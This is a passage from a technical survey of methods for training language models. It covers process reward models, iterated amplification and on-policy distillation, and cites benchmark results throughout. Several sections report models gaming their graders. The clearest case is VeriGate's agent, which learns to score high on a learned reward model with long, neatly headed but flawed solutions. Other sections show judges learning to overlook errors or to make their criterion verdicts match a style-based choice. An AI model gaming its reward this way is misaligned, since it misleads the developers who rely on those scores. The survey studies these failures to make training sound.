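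A simpler reference is the same model with more attempts. *ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026) starts with a question the student answered wrongly. A teacher copy of the model reads the failed answer, writes a reflection on what went wrong, and tries again, for up to two rounds. It never sees the correct solution and is told only whether each attempt was right. The teacher then computes its own probabilities for every token in the student's original answer, with the earlier attempts and its last reflection in context. The student trains to match those probabilities.

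Tang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and tool use. Average accuracy was 61.9% before training, 64.1% after GRPO and 65.5% after ReTeach. The advantage over GRPO varied by benchmark and was less than 0.1 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On a set of physics questions, removing the written reflection lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Accuracy was 63.5% with one round, 64.2% with two and 64.4% with three. The third round added little because it corrected few additional answers.

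How closely the teacher followed the student mattered more. When the teacher was updated to match the student after every training step, the student never beat the untrained model and slowly declined. A teacher that slowly followed the student worked best, while one that never changed gave stable but smaller gains. Expert iteration can also refresh its reference from the agent, but its search adds new evidence from simulated games. In ReTeach, a fully synchronized teacher adds no information when the student's first answer was right, because both then receive the same text and give the same probabilities.

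The outside check here is whether the answer is correct, which is a weaker check than the game result in AlphaGo Zero. It tests the teacher's retry, but not the token grades given to the student's original answer. A retry can also succeed by luck. If reflection has no effect and the model solves a question 30% of the time, at least one of two retries will succeed 51% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also tried training on questions that the teacher never solved. This did not consistently help in mathematics and science. In tool use, giving these questions a small weight helped, perhaps because the checker had rejected many nearly correct answers over optional details.

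### Iterated amplification

All these loops need a result that someone can check. Many important tasks have none, or have one that arrives too late to be useful. The effects of a new transit system, for example, may take ten years to measure. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose iterated amplification for such tasks. The reference is a human working with several copies of the agent:

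1. The human splits a question into smaller ones, such as what each transit plan would cost and whom it would serve.
2. Copies of the agent answer the smaller questions.
3. The human combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The agent trains to give that answer directly, and its improved copies help with harder questions.

At first the agent's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the human can answer alone. As it improves, the team can answer more, so the reference is meant to stay slightly ahead of the agent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the team also inspects the agent during training.

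Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the agent must say where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. A question about eight applications can be split into two questions about four applications each. The agent learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of labeled examples.

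However, a simple program split the problems in these tests, so they don't show that people can split real ones. The tests also used exact basic facts. In general, errors can build up because no final result corrects them. If the agent is right 99% of the time about two applications of the rule, and each later answer depends on two earlier ones, its accuracy falls to 96% for eight applications and 85% for 32, assuming independent errors.

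The main objection is that a team of copies may be no better than one copy, because some problems may not divide into separately solvable parts. Christiano and colleagues reply that the team does not have to be efficient, because the agent still has something to learn if ten copies do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another. Human organizations outperform individuals in many fields despite internal rivalries, which the copies don't have.

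Recent experiments with models that split tasks and call copies of themselves give mixed evidence. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a small model improved on several benchmarks after training on a larger model's runs of this kind, although the way it first split a task strongly affected the result. *DAR* (2026) tested untrained teams on tasks that require applying rules. GPT-5.1 scored 86.3% on an airline task when it answered directly and 12.5% when it delegated to copies. On yes-or-no questions, delegating lowered its score by less than two points and raised another model's score from 59.1% to 69.7%. A model coordinated the work in these tests, and a human might have done better, but an agent trained to imitate the airline team would have become much worse.

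Splitting a task into smaller questions can also leave out what the task was meant to find. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study, delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An agent trained on the combined answers would learn the same omission, and iterated amplification has no game result to reveal it.

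## Step-by-step grading of reasoning: process reward models

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but it cannot easily evaluate each line of the written solution. Developers therefore train process reward models to score every step, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Both learn from labeled examples. Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Step labels come from human raters, rollouts, or a stronger model acting as judge, and each source introduces different kinds of errors.

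### Where step labels come from

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human raters to mark the first step with a major mistake in each solution. A step counted if it stated something incorrect or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. All earlier steps were labeled correct and all later ones incorrect. The raters could see a reference solution but still disagreed a lot. For one agent, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions with right answers, while at least one rater found a mistake in 31.7%.

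Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Raters first had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They mostly saw solutions that the current process reward model scored highly even though the final answer was wrong, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

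*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels reasoning steps without human raters. A language model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used eight continuations per step. A step is correct under a "hard" label if any of the eight reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label is the share that do.

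Rollouts measure whether the model can still succeed after a step, which differs from whether the step is valid. Suppose a step is labeled "correct" if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and each has a 10% chance of success. A wrong step that the model repairs 10% of the time is then labeled "correct" 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A valid step in a problem that the model finishes only 10% of the time is labeled "incorrect" 43% of the time.

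A stronger model can also judge each step directly. This requires no raters or rollouts, but the judge can overlook mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On a set of olympiad problems, the trained model accepted 97.1% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 24.7% of the flawed ones.

### A wrong step with a right answer

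The sources differ most when two mistakes cancel. Consider this problem: a class has 30 students, 40% of them girls, so how many are boys? An agent writes three steps:

1. The class has 30 students, and 40% are girls.
2. 40% of 30 is 18.
3. So there are 18 boys.

The second step is wrong, because 40% of 30 is 12. The third step does not follow from the second, but its answer, 18, happens to be correct. In the table, two of the eight continuations from the second step correct the error, and the other six subtract 18 from 30 and answer 12.

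| Source | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | – | – | Right |
| Human rater | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect, as it follows an error |
| Rollouts, hard label | Correct (8 of 8) | Correct (2 of 8) | Correct (answer is right) |
| Rollouts, soft label | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Judge that finds the error | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Judge that misses it | Correct | Correct | Correct |

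An agent trained on the final answer alone learns to repeat all three steps, and the hard label has the same effect here. The soft label lowers the second step's score, but it would also lower the score of a valid step in a difficult problem.

Zhang and colleagues combine rollouts with a judge, keeping a solution only if the two agree on where the first error is. The rollouts miss the mistake above, so if the judge finds it, the two disagree and the solution is discarded. If the judge misses it too, the flawed solution stays in the training data, labeled correct. This filter kept about 40% of the solutions, and a model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

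### Early comparisons with outcome rewards

The first direct comparisons used models that are now far out of date. Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. In the table, reasoning error is the share of solutions with right answers that contained at least one wrong step, averaged over raters.

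| Training of the agent | Selection | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

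Outcome training reached nearly the same share of right answers as imitation, but the reasoning that led to those answers contained many more errors. The two kinds of reward model performed similarly. Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model's scores matched the human step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. This may be because checking the steps is the easiest way to predict whether a short calculation ends correctly. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on the dataset.

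Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage on harder, competition-style problems. Their process reward model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring solution, chosen from up to 1,860 per problem, was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. The advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

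These two reward models were trained on different solutions. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues replaced human raters with the large process reward model and trained small reward models on the same solutions. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from Uesato and colleagues' results to scale, since the earlier study had fewer than 10,000 step labels. In their own results, a few step labels also worked about as well as many outcome labels.

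Zhang and colleagues later compared the sources of step labels on equal terms by training a 7-billion-parameter model on each. They tested each model on selecting the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

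| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human raters | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A majority vote got 66.2%, more than any of the four. Human labels were best for finding errors, while the team's rollout labels were best for selecting answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that selection counts only the final answer, so a model's result doesn't suffer if it fails to penalize a wrong step that leads to a right answer. Developers who tune a process reward model for selection can therefore turn it into an outcome reward model without noticing. Four published models gave their lowest step score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40%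 of solutions.

The team's final model, with 72 billion parameters and filtered labels, selected the right answer 69.3% of the time and scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. An outcome reward model of the same size selected the right answer 68.9% of the time and scored 38.9. Step labels roughly doubled the score for finding errors but improved answer selection by only 0.4 points.

### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

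Step scores are easier to use for selecting finished solutions than for training an agent. *Math-Shepherd* reports that training Mistral-7B, a small model, on its scores raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. But *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that automatically labeled process rewards had until then improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

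Setlur and colleagues attribute this to what the scores measure. They propose rewarding a step for its progress, or advantage, which is how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. In the class problem, the soft labels give the second step an advantage of −0.75 because the chance of success falls from 1.00 to 0.25. The third step gets +0.75 even though its conclusion does not follow. Unlike a correctness score, a progress score can therefore reward a mistake that happens to help.

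Progress is more useful than the chance of success for deciding which partial solutions a search should continue. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 60% to 55%, while a step in another partial solution raises it from 20% to 40%. A search that ranks by the chance of success keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. Adding each step's advantage, the change it makes in the chance of success, to its score offsets part of the gap between the two.

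The model whose chance of success defines progress is called the prover. It takes the place of the reference but need not be stronger than the agent. For a step *a* in state *s*, the combined signal is

Q_agent(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a).

Q_agent is the agent's own chance of reaching the right answer after the step, and α (alpha) sets the weight of the prover's judgment. The prover has to differ from the agent because training on outcomes already compares each step with the agent's average, so adding the agent's own advantage would provide no new information.

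Each step receives only its own advantage from the prover, not the advantages of later steps, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply. Q_agent keeps the signal tied to the final answer, but a large α could still favor steps that help the prover but not the agent.

### Why the strongest prover is not the best

A prover that can solve the problem from any point gives every step an advantage near zero. If the agent only restates the question, a strong prover still succeeds, just as it would have before. Rewarding the prover's Q-value is worse, because the useless step earns a high score. When Setlur and colleagues trained agents on strong provers' Q-values, the agents learned only to rephrase the question.

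They made stronger provers by letting a model try K times and keep its best answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q and the selection is perfect, K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose one attempt succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one.

| Attempts (K) | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
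| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | Almost 100% | 97% | 3 points |

The gap between the steps doubles when the prover gets four attempts and nearly disappears when it gets 32. In the experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with four attempts also worked better than one with two or 32.

The same reasoning explains how a weaker prover can help a stronger agent. If the agent succeeds 97% of the time after one possible step and 95% after another, its own results barely distinguish them. A weaker prover that succeeds 60% and 20% of the time, respectively, shows clearly which step makes the problem easier. Setlur and colleagues prove that the agent's guaranteed improvement grows with the spread of the prover's advantages across the steps the agent might take, and shrinks if the prover and the agent rank those steps in opposite orders.

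Running a prover at every step would be slow, so they trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict the prover's advantages from sample rollouts. They tested these on competition mathematics with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A search guided by the combined signal was more than 8% more accurate than selecting complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and it reached the same accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less computation. For the 27B agent, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model.

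In reinforcement learning, training with the combined signal gave accuracy more than 7% higher than training with an outcome reward model, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B agent. Both agents soon surpassed it, so imitating it would have held them back, but they could still learn from which steps made its task easier.

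Setlur and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team about what a step score is for. Zhang and colleagues object to rollout labels because they measure the chance of future success rather than whether the current step is correct. Setlur and colleagues reply, in effect, that an agent may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. A tutor who has to show a student valid reasoning needs scores for correctness, while scores for progress suit a developer who wants more right answers and can check them.

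### The case against learned step scores

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, tried process reward models and left them out of its training. They gave three reasons:

- General reasoning does not divide naturally into steps.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels do not scale.
- An agent learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader to keep up costs computing and complicates the process.

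They still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar objection. Checking answers by program removed a learned grader that agents could exploit, and a process reward model brings one back at every step. The paper proposes checking steps by program as well, for example by testing whether each operation returns the declared type of result. However, a step can pass that test and still be a bad idea.

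Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed the exploitation directly in *VeriGate*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models using the product of the step scores from the Qwen team's 7B process reward model as the reward. The scores rose quickly, but accuracy on a set of hard problems barely changed. The trained agent wrote long solutions that earned high scores despite basic errors, under tidy headings such as "Identify the given shapes and their relationships".

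Scoring the agent's solutions with another process reward model confirmed that the agent had learned to score well on one particular model. The solutions averaged 0.51 on the model used to train the agent and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's.

The damage depended on the agent. The 1.5B model got 31.2% of grade-school problems right after this training and 71.1% after training on final answers. The 7B model got 92.0% and 92.3%, respectively.

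### Letting checked answers overrule step scores

VeriGate uses step scores only where checking answers provides no signal. It builds on GRPO, which rewards each answer relative to the others in its group, so the agent learns nothing when every answer is wrong. An agent that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight of eight attempts 66% of the time. In one training set, the 1.5B model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems, and still did on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

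The method treats each group of answers according to its results:

1. If some answers are right and others wrong, training uses only the final answers.
2. If all are right, the step scores stay off, because the agent has already solved the problem.
3. If all are wrong, the process reward model scores the steps. Each step receives the sum of its own score and all later ones, and training favors steps whose sums are above the group's average.

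The table gives the 1.5B model's accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with each benchmark counting equally.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step sums, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step sums, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

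Restricting step scores to the failed groups made the largest difference. Without that restriction, both ways of using step scores did worse than using final answers alone. Agrawal and colleagues report gains over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model, which are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and about a third of the 7B model's gain comes from one more right answer on a 30-question competition.

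The method is also proven to partly resist exploitation. If a habit shifts all the sums for a problem by the same amount, subtracting the average removes the shift. But the proof does not cover a phrase that adds 0.1 to every step score, because in a ten-step solution that phrase adds 1.0 to the sum for the first step and only 0.1 to the sum for the last. Longer solutions would gain the most from such a phrase.

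### Step scores from outcome training

Training only on final answers can also teach a model to grade steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, but it reinforces everything the model wrote. If checking the steps helps the model make the prediction, it should learn to check them better.

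The method, called TIPS, used 3,200 labeled solutions to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The Qwen team's 72B process reward model had scored 78.3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 without special training. A similar model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before labeling the steps and 0.7 when it did not. However, getting better at finding errors barely helped the trained judge choose between answers. It picked the right answer from eight candidates 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training.

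The theory behind TIPS puts a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ difficulty − remaining error − looseness.

Difficulty is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge reasons. Remaining error measures how often the judge's final prediction is wrong, and looseness is how uncertain the outcome remains once the correctness of every step is known. All three are measured in bits. In mathematics, looseness is usually small, because valid steps lead to a right answer and an invalid step usually makes it wrong.

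The class problem is an exception. A judge that notices the false second step may predict that the final answer is wrong and get no reward, while a judge that overlooks the error gets the reward. Training on too many such solutions would teach the judge to overlook mistakes.

Fan and colleagues saw a decline of this kind in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome predictions kept improving, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then fell. They suspect it learned a shortcut for recognizing bad solutions. Stopping training once outcome accuracy leveled off and the judge's answers became shorter helped limit the decline.

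The problem is worse when the steps are less closely tied to the outcome. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained judges to compare two responses to a request, first on separate criteria and then overall. Rewarding only the overall verdict raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge can choose the longer or better-styled response and then make its verdicts on the criteria match.

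Chen and colleagues added a reward for the judge when it agreed with a separate model that was given one criterion at a time and not the overall verdict. They also trained the judge to write better criteria. Supervising the steps directly raised accuracy to 76.7% overall and 65.8% on single criteria.

### Scoring the steps of tool-using agents

Every source of step labels is harder to use for agents that book flights or edit files. Rollouts need to restart from the same point, but some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Raters cannot label a search as they would a line of algebra, because a search that finds nothing may still be a sensible step. TIPS therefore helped less on agent tasks, where it raised the 4B reasoning model's average accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%.

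Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, take step scores from training that has already happened. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model while penalizing it, with strength β (beta), for moving away from its starting version. For that objective, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage. Solving for the advantage gives

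A = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training).

Suppose training raised the probability of looking up a customer's booking from 20% to 60%, and lowered the probability of canceling it at once from 40% to 10%. The lookup scores β × ln 3 = +1.10β, and the cancellation scores −1.39β. A developer with the model from before and after training can compute these scores for every token and combine them into step scores, without labels or rollouts. Oh and colleagues prove that the formula holds even when the environment responds at random.

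They used this score, called progress advantage, to select one of eight attempts on four tool-use benchmarks. The table gives the average success rate. ThinkPRM-14B, a baseline process reward model, had the best average among the general-purpose trained graders.

| Choice of attempt | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
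| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, although they report that one fixed way also beat the alternatives. On one benchmark, both models did better by making a single attempt with the most likely token at each point than with the method.

Progress advantage can also predict whether an attempt will succeed. On 114 retail customer-service tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, made better predictions than progress advantage for three of the four models tested. On 50 airline tasks, progress advantage made better predictions for three of the four.

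The formula assumes that training found the best policy and that the developer has the exact version of the model from before training. Companies rarely release that version, so most of the tests used a more basic one. In a controlled test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the formula with the exact version picked a successful attempt out of 128 on all 64 puzzles. It beat random choice by only 4.1 points with the more basic version. On a puzzle where moves went wrong 20% of the time, the formula fell far short of perfect selection even with the exact version.

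## A stronger model grading every token: on-policy distillation

Progress advantage grades a token by comparing the probabilities that two versions of one model give it. On-policy distillation compares a student's probability with a stronger teacher's instead, and trains the student on the result. The method doesn't need step labels or an answer that a program can check.

### The algorithm

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article that helped popularize the method, describes four steps:

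1. The student writes an answer, and the program records the probability that the student gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the same text and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. This is quick because the teacher writes nothing.
3. The grade for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

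Take the earlier problem about a class of 30, of whom 40% are girls. Suppose the student writes "40% of 30 is 18, so 12 are boys", when there are really 12 girls and 18 boys. With made-up probabilities, three of the tokens might get these grades:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| "18" | 50% | 1% | −3.91 |
| "12" | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |

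Training acts mainly on "18", where the mistake happens. The final answer, 12, is also wrong, but it gets a positive grade because it follows from 18.

In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student was given a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave its lowest grades to tokens that began the misguided phrases. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

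### Forward and reverse KL

If S is the student's probability for a token and T is the teacher's, the two measures of the gap between them are

reverse KL = sum of S × ln(S / T)

forward KL = sum of T × ln(T / S),

where each sum covers all possible tokens. Reverse KL is the student's expected grade with its sign reversed, so training on the grades reduces it.

Suppose the teacher gives two good methods 49.5% each and a bad method 1%. The table compares two students that cannot match it exactly.

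| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Reverse KL favors the student that sticks to one good method, while forward KL favors the other student, even though it picks the bad method a third of the time. This is because forward KL heavily penalizes neglecting something the teacher often does. In practice, the two can perform roughly equally, as *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) reports.

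Developers also choose how many tokens to compare at each position. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe three versions in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The most common version grades only the token that the student wrote. A second compares the whole vocabulary, which is more precise but takes much more memory. The third is a compromise that compares only the most likely tokens. Zhang points out that a negative grade on the token the student wrote makes that token less likely without indicating what should replace it.

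### Why each token stands alone

With the usual discount factor of zero, a token's grade ignores everything that comes after it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* that, to reduce the reverse KL of the whole answer, training would have to give each token the sum of its own grade and all the later ones. If we count only the three tokens in the table, "is" would then score −3.74 instead of +0.05, because it came before the mistake.

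Dropping the later grades removes a lot of noise and allows training on unfinished answers. Thinking Machines Lab tried higher discount factors and found no improvement. If the student can copy the teacher perfectly, dropping them does not affect the final result, because every grade is zero. But a weaker student learns to start the teacher's method even if it cannot finish it.

### The cost compared with outcome training

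Alibaba's Qwen team compared the two kinds of training on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. The AIME'24 mathematics competition has 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| With outcome rewards added | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
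| With on-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time. The 6.8-point gap on AIME'24 is only about two problems, so the saving in computing time is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. But the developer must already have a stronger teacher, and 1,800 GPU hours would not be enough to train one.

Thinking Machines Lab replicated the result. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% on AIME'24 after training on 400,000 prompts with answers written by a larger model. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. By extrapolation, training on more written answers would have taken about two million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The higher figure includes the computation the teacher would need to write those answers. The replication used an 8-billion-parameter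 teacher, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one, but the computation estimate assumes the larger teacher.

### Merging specialists into one model

By 2026, several large developers used on-policy distillation as a standard part of training. Li and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.ai's GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then combining them in one model through on-policy distillation with reverse KL. *Motif 3* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe the same approach with seven and twelve specialists, respectively. Neither model's distillation stage used outcome rewards, although developers often use them to train the specialists. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also uses an earlier version of the student as a teacher. According to *Branch and Consolidate*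 (2026), this protects skills that no specialist covers.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Xiaomi's method. Each specialist starts from the same model as the student and trains on one subject. The student then answers prompts from every subject, and the specialist for that subject grades the answer. The table gives some scores for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters.

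| Benchmark | Student before | Specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |

In a smaller test on three subjects, distillation closed 94% of the gap between the student and the specialists on average. Training one model on the outcome rewards of all three subjects closed 88%, and averaging the specialists' weights closed 33%. Ma and colleagues found that starting the teachers and the student from the same model was critical for stable training.

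### When the stronger teacher is the worse one

A separately trained teacher may reason differently from the student, and a higher test score does not make up for the difference. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base student with four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra outcome training, gave the worst results. Its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of extra training gave the best results.

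To diagnose this, Wang and colleagues took the average token grade in the student's right answers and subtracted the average in its wrong ones. This difference stayed negative for the strongest teacher, meaning it graded tokens in wrong answers higher on average. For the best teacher, the difference started negative and later became positive.

Li and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar benchmark scores. A base student reached higher accuracy with the slightly lower-scoring teacher, a base model that had received only outcome training. At first, this teacher's most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's. The overlap later became similar for both teachers, but the difference in the students' accuracy remained. Outcome training produced the better teacher here but the worst one in Wang and colleagues' study, so a teacher's training method does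 not predict whether it will suit a particular student.

Li and colleagues also took JustRL-1.5B, a small reasoning model that had improved through outcome training, and distilled it from its own earlier version. It lost almost exactly what it had gained. They then used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, and the student fell to about the same level as with the first teacher. The two teachers were nearly equivalent for training the student because both reasoned the way it had before outcome training.

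The student seems to learn a way of reasoning more than correct solutions. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) selected 7,000 problems that two teachers both solved and 7,000 that both failed, with one attempt at each. Before training, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 13.0% over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | After training on problems both solved | After training on problems both failed |
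|---|---|---|
| 4B, with extra outcome training | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| 8B, without it | 13.2% | 14.2% |

The 4B teacher doubled the student's score even with problems the teacher could not solve. Yang and colleagues found that successful students learned to be uncertain at the same points as their teacher, which keeps other lines of reasoning open at those points. They also found that changing where a teacher was uncertain, without changing its ranking of tokens, was enough to improve a student.

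When the teacher and student differ too much, Li and colleagues recommend first training the student on the teacher's answers. This increased the initial overlap between the two and let runs succeed that would otherwise have failed.

### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

A teacher that can solve a problem may fail when continuing from the middle of a bad attempt. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher continued the student's answers from eight cutoff points, ranging from the beginning to about seven-eighths of the way through, and wrote 16 continuations from each point.

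When the student's answer was right, the teacher's accuracy never fell below 0.93. On problems that the teacher could usually solve but the student got wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell from 0.82 at the beginning to 0.29 at the last cut. By then, half of the teacher's failed continuations ended in the same wrong answer as the student's. About a third of all training tokens came at points where fewer than one in five of the teacher's continuations were correct.

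The teacher could still point out errors. Another model judged 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher flagged to be real, and this share did not clearly drop where the teacher's continuations failed. These figures don't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

Jiang and colleagues explain why the grades then do little to correct the student. After a mistake, a good teacher splits its probability between carrying on and turning back with a word such as "Wait". Suppose it gives "Wait" 40%, while the student gives it 0.1%. "Wait" would get a grade of +5.99, but the student writes it only once in every thousand times it reaches that point. The rest of the time, the student carries on and gets a mild −0.51. Forward KL does put weight on "Wait", but the student's text still continues down the wrong path. The teacher can put high probability on "Wait" again at the next token and the one after,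 but the text never includes the correction that would follow that word.

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a capable 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it often got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student kept moving closer to its teacher by KL divergence. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the score on 30 test problems changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points in three repeats of one configuration. The same program improved a weaker student on easier problems, from 43.6% to 48.2%.

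This result is hard to reconcile with *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, where students gained from problems that even their teachers had failed. Those students presumably made many mistakes on these problems too. The two studies used different teachers, and the student that declined was much stronger at the start, so wrong answers alone may not explain the decline.

### Repairing the text with a critique

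CriticOPD, the method proposed in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, makes use of the teacher's remaining ability to find errors:

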